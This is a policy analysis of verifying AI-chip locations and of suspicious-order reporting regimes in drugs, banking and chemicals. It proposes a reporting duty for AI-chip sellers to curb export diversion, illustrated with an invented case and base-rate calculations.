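How much a location check reveals depends on its design. A basic ping needs only the chip's identity, its signature and the time of the reply. Transformer reports that this method doesn't expose the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protect information about identifiable people, and a record that a particular accelerator is somewhere near Frankfurt will rarely contain such information.

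Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Even without personal information, data on how busy each chip is could show a competitor when a company is training a large model. A company that must keep sensitive records in its own country might also object to sending regular reports to an American cloud service. The CAIS Action Fund responds that under the Chip Security Act, companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This rules out a live government feed, but BIS could still demand relevant records in an investigation. Collecting only the data required for a ping would protect companies better than promising to limit who can see the rest.

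Data centers usually block unexpected incoming connections because any program that accepts messages from outside gives attackers something to probe. A location system can avoid needing such connections if the customer's server opens the connection to the landmark, which then sends the random number over it. The chip can reuse its existing attestation functions, and the software doesn't need permission to change settings or read customers' work. A flaw in the software could still expose the data it collects, and someone who took over the landmarks could make chips that are where they should be appear to be missing. These risks would be smaller if independent experts could examine the software, as they can with Nvidia's published agent.

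Critics sometimes compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison because a location check doesn't decrypt anything. That is a good answer for a simple ping, but it would apply less well to a system that could also disable a chip in the wrong place. IAPS mentioned this possibility, which it calls "region locking", in the same 2024 report that recommended pings. Region locking would bring the security risks mentioned earlier, so customers have good reason to want it kept separate from location checks.

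Hoefer also argues that tracking could do more harm than good while the United States is negotiating AI deals with other governments. Foreign buyers may prefer a Chinese chip to one that reports its location to an American company, even if they have nothing to hide. IAPS, by contrast, argues that tracking could make trade easier. If sellers could show where their chips were, the government would have less need for export bans or license requirements covering whole countries, and honest buyers there could get chips more easily. There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger. A customer in a country that now needs a license might accept location checks in exchange for faster approval, but a German company that already buys without one would gain nothing.

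### China's accusation against Nvidia

The dispute over trust became public in the summer of 2025, before Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence. China's internet regulator called in the company over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, the chip designed for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

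A few days later, a senior US official confirmed that the government was exploring better location tracking for chips and said the discussion included possible "software or physical changes" (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). American researchers had proposed both location checks and remote restrictions, but that doesn't show that the H20 had either. When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence that December, it stated that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

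The accusation also served China's interest in promoting its own chips, so it is weak evidence of a real flaw. But it shows how a foreign government can use even a proposed safeguard to discourage purchases. Publishing the software only partly addresses this problem, because a buyer who distrusts Nvidia can inspect the agent's code but not everything inside the chip.

For chips that BIS has licensed for China, such as the H200, a ping would have limited value. It could help show that a chip had stayed near the city named in the license application, but its timing couldn't distinguish a civilian company from a military laboratory in the same city.

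## What suspicious-order reporting has achieved in drugs, banking and chemicals

A distributor that refuses a suspicious order for AI chips doesn't have to tell anyone, so the buyer can try another distributor. By contrast, American drug companies must report suspicious orders for controlled drugs, and American banks must report suspicious transactions. Shops in the European Union must report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, chemicals that people can turn into homemade explosives.

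| | Controlled drugs (US) | Banking (US) | Explosives precursors (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Registered manufacturers and distributors | Banks and many other financial firms | Anyone who sells the chemicals, and online marketplaces |
| What triggers a report | An order of unusual size, pattern or frequency | Reason to suspect a crime, generally from $5,000 for banks | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer wants to make explosives |
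| Deadline | On discovery | 30 days, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect | 24 hours |
| Must the sale stop? | Yes, unless the seller clears the suspicion | No | No, but the seller may refuse |
| Who receives the reports | The Drug Enforcement Administration | A Treasury database that investigators can search | A national contact point, usually the police |
| Known results | Very poor until at least 2017, with little public evidence since | Useful in many investigations, though most reports get no known response | Several foiled attacks, but no published count of reports |

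### The duty on drug distributors

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers every company that makes or distributes controlled drugs, such as the opioid painkiller oxycodone. A 1971 regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), requires each company to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to tell the DEA when it finds one. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large, unusually frequent or substantially different from the normal pattern.

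Suppose a pharmacy usually buys 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month. An order for 20,000 would be unusually large, and weekly orders for 5,000 would be unusually frequent. Either is enough for a report, even if the distributor has no evidence that the pharmacy is breaking the law.

A case about Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio wholesaler, clarified what a distributor must do next. The company's software held orders that looked abnormal, and employees were supposed to investigate them. The DEA found that they rarely did, according to Justia's summary of *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017). The agency revoked the registration the company needed to sell controlled drugs, and the D.C. Circuit (2017) upheld the decision.

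The court described the reporting duty as "relatively modest", because the distributor only has to give the DEA basic information. Investigators can then combine reports from the whole supply chain. After reporting an order, the distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate, and may ship only if it finds that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

The court also accepted that any order the software held was presumptively suspicious, so Masters' own system produced evidence against it. The ruling makes it risky for a company to ignore its software's warnings, but it also gives the company a reason to make the software flag fewer orders.

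The ruling left some doubt about whether a distributor must report an order that it promptly investigates and clears. DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020), a proposed rule, offered distributors two options for an order that raised suspicion. They could decline it and report it immediately, or investigate for up to seven days and ship it without a report only if they had resolved every suspicion.

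### Why distributors kept shipping opioids

Between 2006 and 2012, drug companies supplied American pharmacies with about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, according to DEA data that became public in 2019 after newspapers sued for it. Many went to patients who needed them, but distributors also filled large numbers of orders they should have reported.

McKesson, one of the three largest drug distributors, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013. It reported 16 of them as suspicious, or about one in 100,000. In 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million over its reporting failures in several states. That was less than 0.1% of its revenue that year, small enough for a company to treat as an ordinary business expense.

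Prosecutors found that staff at Rochester Drug Cooperative (RDC), a smaller distributor in New York, had marked about 8,300 orders as "orders of interest" between 2012 and 2016, but the company reported only four to the DEA. The Justice Department accused RDC of knowingly failing to report some suspicious orders and of misrepresenting its customer checks to the agency. In 2023 a judge sentenced its former chief executive to 27 months in prison.

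Reports that did reach the DEA often went unread. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the database the DEA set up for these reports in 2008 held reports from only eight of the about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors required to file them. Those eight had broken DEA rules before and had signed agreements to report to headquarters.

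Everyone else sent reports to local DEA offices, as the regulation required, and nobody copied them into the database. When the inspectors asked several offices for these reports, staff could not find them and did not know they had to keep them. One manager called the database a "joke", and local staff had no access to it until 2017.

The reports were also hard to use because the regulation didn't require distributors to explain why an order was suspicious. Companies applied different standards, so an investigator could not easily tell a clerical oddity from a pharmacy supplying drug dealers. Some distributors sent only monthly lists of large purchases after shipping the drugs, and in December 2007 the DEA told them that this did not meet the reporting requirement.

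The DEA also collected records of transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs from about 1,100 companies, whether or not anyone found the transactions suspicious. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the agency waited until it had a full year of data before looking for suspicious buyers. It might not notice a problem that began in 2018 until 2019. The records also left out some opioids, such as tramadol.

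Even when the DEA identified an offender, it was often slow to act. It can order a company, pharmacy or doctor to immediately stop handling controlled drugs. It issued 142 such orders in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, but rarely used them from 2013. In cases with an ordinary hearing, the agency's head took about ten months on average to make a final decision after receiving the judge's recommendation. The accused could usually keep trading in the meantime.

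Distributors argue that they were not the main cause of the opioid crisis. In Chain Drug Review's *HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*, their trade association says that the DEA itself kept raising the limits on opioid production. The inspector general confirms this, reporting that the 2013 limit for oxycodone was more than four times the 2002 limit. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted a related defense in 2022, finding that the three largest distributors had substantially complied with their duties and that doctors' prescribing had driven the volume of pills. An appeals court revived the case in October 2025.

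This defense has some merit. If a doctor prescribes too many pills to a real patient, the pharmacy's order may look normal to the distributor, particularly if doctors all over the region do the same. But the defense doesn't explain why RDC reported only four of the orders its own staff had singled out.

### Changes since 2018

Congress tried to fix several of these faults in the SUPPORT Act of October 2018. The act put the definition of a suspicious order into law and raised the maximum civil penalty for an opioid distributor that fails to report one from $10,000 to $100,000. According to PolicyRisk, the act also gave the government one year to create a central database and required the government to share the reports with state officials. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* explains that companies must now notify both the head of the agency and the local office, and that filing with the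 database meets this requirement.

The Act also requires the DEA to tell distributors how many other companies supply a pharmacy and how many opioids the pharmacy buys in total. A pharmacy that orders 5,000 tablets from each of six distributors may look normal to all six, and only the combined figure shows that it bought 30,000.

Court settlements went further than the Act. The National Law Review puts the fines from DEA actions between 2007 and 2016 at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022 the three largest distributors agreed to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse to combine their sales data, and to stop sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders. Similar pressure from managers allegedly helped Super Micro's servers reach China.

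DEA training slides from 2024 indicate that distributors now report to the central system. There is little public evidence of what the DEA does with the reports or how many lead to an investigation.

The higher penalties have probably made some distributors too cautious. The New York Times reported in March 2023 that pharmacists were struggling to fill valid prescriptions because distributors had tightened their limits after the settlement. The affected drugs included treatments for anxiety and attention disorders as well as opioids. Distributors often would not tell a pharmacy its limit, because a dishonest pharmacy could then keep its orders just below it.

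### Suspicious activity reports in banking

Banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to Mondaq, a financial institution must file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone used the institution, or tried to use it, for a crime. The duty generally starts at $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money-transfer companies.

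A report typically develops in this way:

1. Software flags a payment, for example because a small company has received far more money than usual.
2. An employee looks at the customer's business and history, and closes the alert if there is an innocent explanation.
3. If the suspicion remains, the bank has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must also telephone the authorities about urgent matters, such as ongoing money laundering.
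4. The report goes into a database that federal and state investigators can search.

A bank that reports a suspicious payment may still carry it out and keep the customer. In 2020, journalists obtained more than 2,100 leaked reports (the FinCEN Files), which described over $2 trillion in transactions. The journalists found that large banks had often continued to move money for customers they had reported. Keeping the customer can help investigators watch a suspect without alarming him, but it also means that reporting alone doesn't stop a crime.

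Federal law protects the bank from civil lawsuits over the report, so a customer can't win damages because the suspicion was wrong. It also forbids the bank to tell anyone involved that it has filed one, which avoids warning guilty customers but leaves innocent ones no chance to explain.

### Too many reports and too few

Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take about 1.5 million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 850 people. FinCEN, which collects the reports, has roughly 300 employees. Most reports therefore go unread until an investigator searches the database for a name or account they mention.

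The best-known figure on the use of banks' suspicious-activity reports comes from a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in one year and filed 640,000 reports. Among banks that tracked responses, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4 percent of its reports.

Some of the other 96 percent may still have been useful, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank, and an old report may become valuable when its subject turns up in another case. The lobby group also had an interest in showing that the reporting duty was wasteful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and found in 2020 that about 72 percent had used bank reports in their investigations. But that figure counts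 people rather than reports, and it covers the use of routine reports of large cash transactions too. The two surveys are compatible, because most investigators can find something useful in a database even if most of the reports in it never help a case.

Banks have a clear reason to report too much, because the government can fine them heavily for missing a crime but rarely punishes an unnecessary report. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this in 2007 as a problem of "crying wolf". In his model, as fines for failing to report rise, banks report weaker suspicions, and each report becomes less useful to investigators choosing whom to pursue. Above a certain level, fines in the model make the whole system less effective.

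Some banks still report too little. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For years it had left most of its transactions outside its automated monitoring while criminals laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through it. A high total number of reports can therefore hide large gaps, because the bank that most needs attention may not be monitoring its transactions.

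### Asking banks to watch for export evasion

Since 2022, BIS and FinCEN have used this system to look for violations of export controls. Their first joint alert, in June 2022, was about goods going to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It gave banks 22 red flags, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm notes that a bank may see the payment for an export when it receives the money for the exporter or handles the payment for another bank. The alert also asked banks to include "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in any related report so that investigators could find it.

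Banks filed 333 reports with that phrase between June 28, 2022, and July 12, 2023 (Export Compliance Daily, 2023), or about six a week. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious transactions. BIS used some of them to open investigations and to add companies to the Entity List. Neither agency has said how many of the 333 led to either result, so a success rate can't be calculated.

At 20 minutes each, one person could read all 333 reports in about three weeks. FinCEN was also able to study them as a group, and in September 2023 it published an analysis of how Russian buyers obtained American goods (described in a JD Supra post).

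The number may be small because export evasion is rare among the transactions banks see, or because banks are bad at recognizing it. The second is probably at least part of the reason, since a bank sees the payment but not the goods. Some banks may also have described export evasion without using the phrase.

The two agencies widened the program with a new alert in November 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023) reports that this was their third alert and that it introduced the phrase "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" for evasion anywhere in the world. The alert therefore covers chips going to China through Malaysia. FinCEN says its red flags focus on advanced technologies and can help exporters with their own checks. An exporter who recognizes one of those red flags has no duty to report it, although its bank does.

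Filing can also create work for the bank. Arnold & Porter (2023) warns that a grand jury subpoena may follow an export-related report. A bank might avoid using the phrase because it doesn't want to hand over years of records, but leaving out the suspicion altogether would be riskier.

Because the reports are secret, the public can't tell whether the alerts have helped in any chip case. Prosecutors traced wire payments in the Janford and Earthmade cases, but have not said whether a bank alerted them or they found the payments later.

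### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Chemicals that can be used in bombs often also have ordinary uses. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair, and acetone removes nail polish. EU law bans the public from buying the most dangerous chemicals above certain concentrations, unless a country issues licenses for them. Others, including acetone, remain on open sale, but sellers must report suspicious purchases.

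The current rules, Regulation 2019/1148 (European Union, 2019), cover everyone who makes these chemicals available on the market, online or offline. Under Article 9, a suspicious customer may be vague about the chemical's intended use, ask for an unusual quantity or combination, refuse to show identification, or insist on paying a large sum in cash.

A seller or online marketplace must report a purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. According to a European Parliament summary, the seller may refuse the sale but doesn't have to, and each country must have a contact point that takes reports day and night. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists these contact points, most of which belong to the police. Germany has 16, one for each state.

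The clearest success came in 2015, under an earlier version of the law, when a shop in Germany reported a suspicious purchase and the police then prevented what the European Commission describes as a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt. The Commission said in its 2018 evaluation that reports had helped to stop attacks in several other cases, but it withheld the details for security reasons.

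Reporting also increased after the earlier law took effect, according to a European Parliament summary of a 2017 review. The increase may reflect greater awareness among shops rather than more plots. The Commission's evaluation found that reporting varied widely between countries, but it doesn't identify which countries did better or why.

The evaluation gives more detail about failures. Attackers had bought chemicals by falsely claiming to be professional users, a term the law did not define. Some buyers varied the timing, method and quantity of their purchases to avoid being reported. In one recent attack, the perpetrators had ordered chemicals online from different addresses. All of these chemicals were on open sale with the reporting duty as the only safeguard, and it failed.

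Online sellers were a particular weakness. Many asked for no identification and did not mention the law. They also see only an order, so they can't notice, as a shop assistant can, that a customer seems nervous or doesn't know what the chemical is for. Physical shops with high staff turnover had problems too, because they had to keep training new employees to recognize the products.

The 2019 regulation added online marketplaces to the reporting duty, but nobody has yet published a full evaluation of the change. The European Commission held a public consultation from March to June 2025. Its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda notes that extremists remain interested in homemade explosives, but says of the review only that it is under way. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU law, says the revision may extend the rules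 to other dangerous chemicals.

### Which features mattered

The best-documented lesson is that somebody has to collect and read the reports. The inspector general found that the DEA lacked reports from more than 99 percent of the companies in its database and could not find the reports filed on paper. It is less certain how many deaths a working database would have prevented, since many opioids reached users through prescriptions that no distributor would have questioned.

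Good evidence also shows that a legal duty alone doesn't make companies report. McKesson and RDC were both required to report suspicious orders and had systems for spotting them, but reported almost none for years. The government could show this only because it eventually compared their reports with their own order records. An authority that sees only the reports can't tell a company that receives few suspicious orders from one that fails to report them.

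The evidence on over-reporting is weaker. Banks file far more reports than anyone can read, but no study has measured how many crimes investigators miss as a result. It is plausible, as the 333 export reports suggest, that a narrow subject and a searchable label make reports easier to use. But the number that led to cases is unknown, so nobody can show that they were more useful than ordinary bank reports.

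Combining information from several sellers should also help, because buyers in both the drug and chemical trades split their orders among sellers. The new opioid clearinghouse is the most direct test of this idea, but no one has published a comparison of diversion before and after it started. Even if diversion fell, it would be hard to credit the clearinghouse, because distributors tightened their limits and doctors prescribed fewer opioids in the same years.

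The effects of reporting deadlines, secrecy and legal protection are largely unknown. A 24-hour deadline makes sense when a buyer may build a bomb within days, and 30 days would often be too long for goods that can leave the country in an afternoon. Protection from lawsuits should make companies more willing to report, and forbidding them to tell customers about a report should keep suspects from destroying evidence. But American banks have had all three kinds of rule for decades, so there is no similar group of banks without them to compare.

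It is harder to decide whether the seller should have to stop the sale. The drug rule keeps the goods out of the wrong hands if the company follows it. The banking rule lets investigators trace money later through the records it leaves, but pills leave no such records. Under the stricter drug rule, honest buyers sometimes go without, as the pharmacies' shortages showed.

Comparing EU countries could provide better evidence on several of these points, because they have the same reporting duty but different contact points, training and penalties. If the Commission published the number of reports per country and what the police did with them, researchers could check whether the countries with more reports also stopped more attacks.

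## A reporting duty for AI chip orders

American sellers of AI chips generally have no duty to report suspicious orders, so if one seller refuses a buyer, the next may not know about it. For example, Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia put it on an internal no-sell list. The server makers and resellers that could still supply Megaspeed may not have known it was on the list.

### What sellers can already report

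BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "Know Your Customer" guidance, lets a seller rely on what the customer says unless the seller sees a red flag. The seller then has to ask about the end use, end user and destination. If the answers don't remove the concern, the seller should either drop the deal or send BIS the facts, normally as a license application, and wait. A seller can therefore follow the guidance by dropping the deal without reporting it to BIS.

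*Partnering against export crime*, an older FreightWaves trade-press article, states that companies have no legal obligation to report suspicious export requests. The November 2026 rule does not appear to have changed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its summary of the rule that data centers, foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, but the only reports the summary mentions concern license-free sales to American-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes doesn't include a duty to report refused orders either. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

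Some narrower duties exist. Foundries must report on certain chip designers every quarter, companies must correct what they have told the government about a shipment, and banks must report suspicious payments. These duties usually don't apply to a distributor that refuses an order.

A seller can still report voluntarily. BIS accepts tips from anyone through its *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* and a telephone hotline, and the agency says it relies heavily on businesses to learn of possible violations. Businesses are well placed to help because sellers "may well be the first parties contacted" by illegal buying networks, according to BIS's *Things to look for in export transactions!* (2011). But BIS's *Know your customer guidance* warns that the form generates no return e-mail, so a company may never learn whether its tip was useful.

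BIS can also approach sellers itself. In guidance on diversion risks, BIS (2024) describes "Project Guardian" requests, in which it asks a company to watch for a particular buyer or for inquiries about a particular item. If either appears, the company should refuse or at least suspend the order and call the local enforcement office. Volunteering information in response counts in the company's favor in any later enforcement case, even an unrelated one. BIS also sends "red flag" letters to warn a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item before.

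These tools work only if BIS already knows about the buyer or the item, so they don't help when a distributor is the first to notice a new front company.

### Who would report, and when

The Chip Security Act would require some companies to report evidence that chips have been diverted after a sale. A duty to report suspicious orders would apply earlier, while other sellers could still refuse the buyer. The following design is an illustration rather than a published proposal, and it borrows from the drug and banking rules and from tools BIS already has.

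Each company in the supply chain would report what it is well placed to notice:

| Who reports | Signs it could notice | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | A customer refuses an inspection, or several server makers request chips for the same site | Small sales by resellers |
| Server maker | A customer's orders outgrow its data centers, or a server comes in for repair from an unexpected country | What the customer buys from other server makers |
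| Distributor or reseller | A new company pays through an unrelated firm or declines installation and support | Where the servers go after delivery |
| Broker | A buyer wants to stay unnamed or to split one order among several sellers | Whether the servers reach the stated site |
| Freight forwarder | The customer changes the address late or asks for unmarked boxes | Who will use the chips |
| Data-center operator | Several sellers ask about the same space, or the expected servers never arrive | Who paid for the servers |

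The designer can't do this alone. Caro notes that Nvidia concedes in its latest annual report that "the end customer and shipping location may be different". Forwarders also matter because, as Avellar points out, timing a chip's replies reveals little while the chip is being shipped or stored, which is when a forwarder has it.

The law would also have to define what triggers a report. If it required a report only when a company had "reason to suspect" diversion, a careless company could say that it had suspected nothing. A fixed list of signs would be easier to enforce, but smugglers would learn to avoid them. The law could combine the two by requiring a report whenever a company:

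- refuses or holds an order because of a red flag
- puts a customer on a no-sell list
- receives a request to hide what the goods are or where they are going
- has other reasons to suspect diversion

Requiring a report for every hold would be particularly useful against pressure from sales managers. In the Super Micro case, BIS would have learned of each hold on Company-1's shipments even if a manager got it lifted the next day. But a company could avoid reports by placing fewer holds, so BIS would need to compare companies' reports with their order records from time to time. The government discovered that drug distributors were hardly reporting anything by making the same comparison.

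### What a useful report contains

BIS has received reports that it couldn't use. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, said that it had been able to act on about 13 percent of the bank reports it had reviewed (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS ‘Asking More’ of Banking Export Compliance Teams, Senior Official Says* (2024)). Those reports contributed to investigative leads, proposed Entity List additions or other enforcement work.

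Axelrod listed six features that made a report much more likely to be useful. The report should begin with a summary naming the people or companies of concern, and put the transaction details in an attachment, because the narrative can spoil their formatting. It should show an obvious connection to the United States and describe recent activity, since BIS can rarely act on events more than five years old. It should also cite the exact source of any damaging information and explain how the foreign party is linked to a country or company of concern.

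A standard form for chip orders could include most of these features. The chip's model and classification number would show the American connection, even in a sale between two companies in Singapore. The form would also list the buyer's registration number, owners and directors, the source of payment, the delivery address, and the data center's available power. If the chips had already shipped, the seller would add their serial numbers.

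The form should also state whether the buyer has asked for a quote, placed an order, paid or received the goods. Otherwise, if an honest company asked three sellers for quotes on the same 64 servers, BIS might conclude that it wanted 192.

### Deadlines and holds

The company could send a short alert by the end of the next working day and the full report within ten days, since the banks' 30-day deadline would be too slow for chips. BIS already lets companies disclose their own violations in two stages, though it allows much more time for the second.

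A duty to hold suspicious orders would add little to current law for sellers, because BIS may already treat a company that ships despite an unexplained red flag as having known about the violation. A hold would matter more for a freight forwarder that already has the boxes. The forwarder could keep them for five working days after alerting BIS, then release them unless BIS objected. BIS could stop the shipment for longer by using an "is informed" letter, which is a notice to a particular company that it needs a license for specified goods or customers.

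A data-center operator has no shipment to stop, and switching off the servers would alert the tenant. Keeping them running while BIS investigates would be better, but the law would have to allow this explicitly, because General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to store or service chips they know are there illegally.

### Protecting the seller and the buyer

A buyer who loses a large order might sue the seller for defamation. Banks are protected from such lawsuits, and chip sellers would need the same protection, except when they knew that a report was false.

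Sellers might also worry that their reports would become evidence against them. Suppose a reseller reports an order, receives a convincing explanation and ships the servers, which then go to China. The report would show that the reseller had once been suspicious. The law could provide that a report doesn't by itself prove knowledge of a violation, as long as the seller recorded how it resolved its doubts. BIS already advises companies to keep such records when they sell to a customer that BIS has warned them about.

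The seller could tell the buyer that it was refusing the order but not that it had filed a report. As with bank reports, this secrecy would be hard on innocent customers, such as a start-up that several sellers had suddenly turned away. To limit the damage, BIS's warnings to other sellers could expire after six months unless the agency had found more evidence, and a buyer could ask BIS to review its case.

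Sellers would also need a response to their reports. BIS could send a receipt immediately, then say within 60 days whether it could use the report and what was missing. It would not have to reveal whether it was investigating anyone. If BIS published the number of reports and their results each year, outsiders could judge whether the system was worth its cost.

### One order and three reports

Larkfield Trading, an invented company, registered in Manila four months ago. It asks a distributor for 64 servers with eight H100s each, or 512 accelerators. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $12.8 million. A company in Dubai will pay, and the servers will go to a data center in Manila.

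BIS would normally have no advance notice of the sale, since H100s generally need no license for the Philippines and the order's 8.1 million TPP is below the threshold in the rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. With a reporting duty, events might go as follows:

1. On Monday, the distributor asks who the Dubai company is. Larkfield calls it an investor but sends no documents. The data center's operator says that Larkfield has leased 300 kilowatts, while 64 servers would draw about 640 kilowatts before cooling.
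2. On Tuesday, the distributor refuses the order and sends BIS an alert.
3. On Wednesday, Larkfield orders 20, 20 and 24 servers from three resellers and pays from its own account. Each order fits within the 300 kilowatts.
4. On Thursday, two of the resellers ask the operator to confirm that Larkfield has enough space. The operator remembers the distributor's call and reports all three inquiries.
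5. On Friday, BIS connects the two reports and sends Project Guardian requests to companies that sell servers in the region. Two of the resellers suspend their orders.
6. The third has already given 20 servers to a freight forwarder. The following Monday, Larkfield asks the forwarder to deliver them to a warehouse near Manila's airport and to quote a price for flying them to Hong Kong. The forwarder holds the servers and reports the request.

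The three companies would file reports like these:

| Part of the report | Distributor | Data-center operator | Freight forwarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Larkfield, its director and the Dubai company | Larkfield, as a tenant | Larkfield, as the recipient |
| Transaction | Order for 64 servers with 512 H100s, refused before payment | Lease of 300 kilowatts, with no servers installed yet | Shipment of 20 servers with 160 H100s, now on hold |
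| Reason for suspicion | The company is new, an unexplained third party would pay, and the site has less than half the power needed | Three sellers have asked about the same space within four days | The customer wants a different delivery address and a flight to Hong Kong |
| Attachments | Emails, the proposed payment details and a note of the call with the operator | The lease and the sellers' inquiries | The invoice, serial numbers and new delivery instructions |
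| What the filer doesn't know | Whether Larkfield has approached other sellers | How many servers each reseller has agreed to supply | That another seller has refused Larkfield |

On its own, the distributor's report could describe a disorganized start-up that planned to lease more power later, and the operator's could describe a careful buyer comparing offers. The request for a flight to Hong Kong is the strongest sign of diversion, but it is only a request. Together, the reports give BIS enough reason to stop the servers and question Larkfield's director.

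This is a best case. If BIS took three weeks to connect the reports, all 64 servers could be in China by then.

### Connecting the reports

BIS could connect reports most reliably through details that rarely match by accident, such as a registration number, bank account or telephone number. Names are less reliable because spellings vary and a smuggler can register a new company for each order. Larkfield's director could have used three companies, but all three would still have needed a plausible site. BIS could add up the power required by all the orders for a site and compare it with the capacity leased there. The three orders would again total 640 kilowatts.

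However, none of the three resellers had reason to suspect its own order, so none would have filed a report. BIS learned of the orders only because the operator noticed the inquiries. A more careful smuggler could avoid this by naming a different data center for each order.

BIS could find more of these split orders if sellers reported every large order, as drug companies report transactions in tightly controlled drugs. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have required something similar. According to a summary on JD Supra, one of its license exceptions covered up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each final recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The recipient had to provide a certification, which BIS would receive within 30 days of the export. Reporting all large orders would create more work for honest sellers, and competitors or spies would have more to gain from stealing the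 data.

Another option is a lookup service where resellers would enter the buyer and site before shipping. It would return either no match or an instruction to hold the order and call BIS. A smuggler with a friend at a reseller could use the service to find out whether BIS suspected him, so BIS would have to log every search and investigate those not tied to a real order.

### How many reports would be right

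Most reports would concern honest buyers, even if sellers screened orders fairly well. Suppose, for illustration, that sellers receive 10,000 orders and that 1 percent of them, or 100, are attempts to divert chips. If their screening flags 80 percent of these and 5 percent of the 9,900 honest orders, sellers would file 80 correct reports and 495 false alarms. About 14 percent of the 575 reports would be correct.

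In general, if d is the share of orders meant for diversion, s the share of those that the screen catches, and f the share of honest orders that it wrongly flags:

share of reports that are right = d × s ÷ (d × s + (1 − d) × f)

The result depends heavily on d, which nobody knows. With the same screen and 10,000 orders:

| Orders meant for diversion | Correct reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
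|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |

The 14 percent is close to Axelrod's 13 percent, but the two figures measure different things. BIS may be unable to act on a correct report that lacks details, and a report about an innocent buyer may still contain a useful lead.

A second check can make the reports considerably more accurate. Suppose that for each of the 575 flagged orders, someone calls the data center and asks the buyer to explain who is paying. If this clears 90 percent of the honest buyers but also mistakenly clears 10 percent of the smugglers, 72 correct reports and about 50 false alarms remain. About 59 percent of the reports would then be correct, but 28 of the 100 diversions would get through instead of 20.

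The second check has to use new evidence. If it relied only on the same website and company register, it might clear just 20 percent of the honest buyers. Even if it identified 90 percent of the smugglers, 396 false alarms would remain and only 15 percent of the reports would be right.

Sellers could make the second check before reporting, but BIS would then never hear about the buyers they cleared, including the eight smugglers. It would be better to keep the short alerts for all 575 orders in a searchable database and send investigators only the 122 or so that the second check doesn't clear. If one of the eight tried another seller, BIS could still find the earlier alert.

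### Defensive filing and BIS's capacity

Fines for missing a suspicious order would encourage sellers to report almost anything, as banks do. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 orders are diversions, and that the threat of fines leads sellers to flag 20 percent of honest orders instead of 5 percent and catch 90 percent of diversions instead of 80 percent. They would file 90 correct reports and 1,980 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of their reports would be correct. They would catch ten more diversions but file almost 1,500 more false alarms.

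BIS could discourage unnecessary reports by penalizing companies for ignoring clear warning signs or hiding orders, but not for reasonable judgments that turned out to be wrong. It could also return reports that gave no specific reason for suspicion. A minimum order size would reduce the number of reports, although smugglers would then split their orders to stay below it.

Reading the reports would probably not be the main difficulty. At three hours each, 575 reports would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one analyst's working year. The nervous sellers' 2,070 reports would occupy three to four analysts for a year. These numbers depend on the invented total of 10,000 orders, but there are far fewer sales of AI servers than bank transactions.

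Acting on the reports would be harder, because someone would have to visit sites, obtain records and stop shipments within days. Avellar argues that methods for detecting violations only work if investigations follow, and BIS has had trouble completing the checks it already does. Lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If BIS couldn't respond to an alert within a few days, the duty would mainly produce evidence for later prosecutions. It would be sensible to limit the duty to the largest American sellers and forwarders at first, and extend it once BIS could handle their reports.

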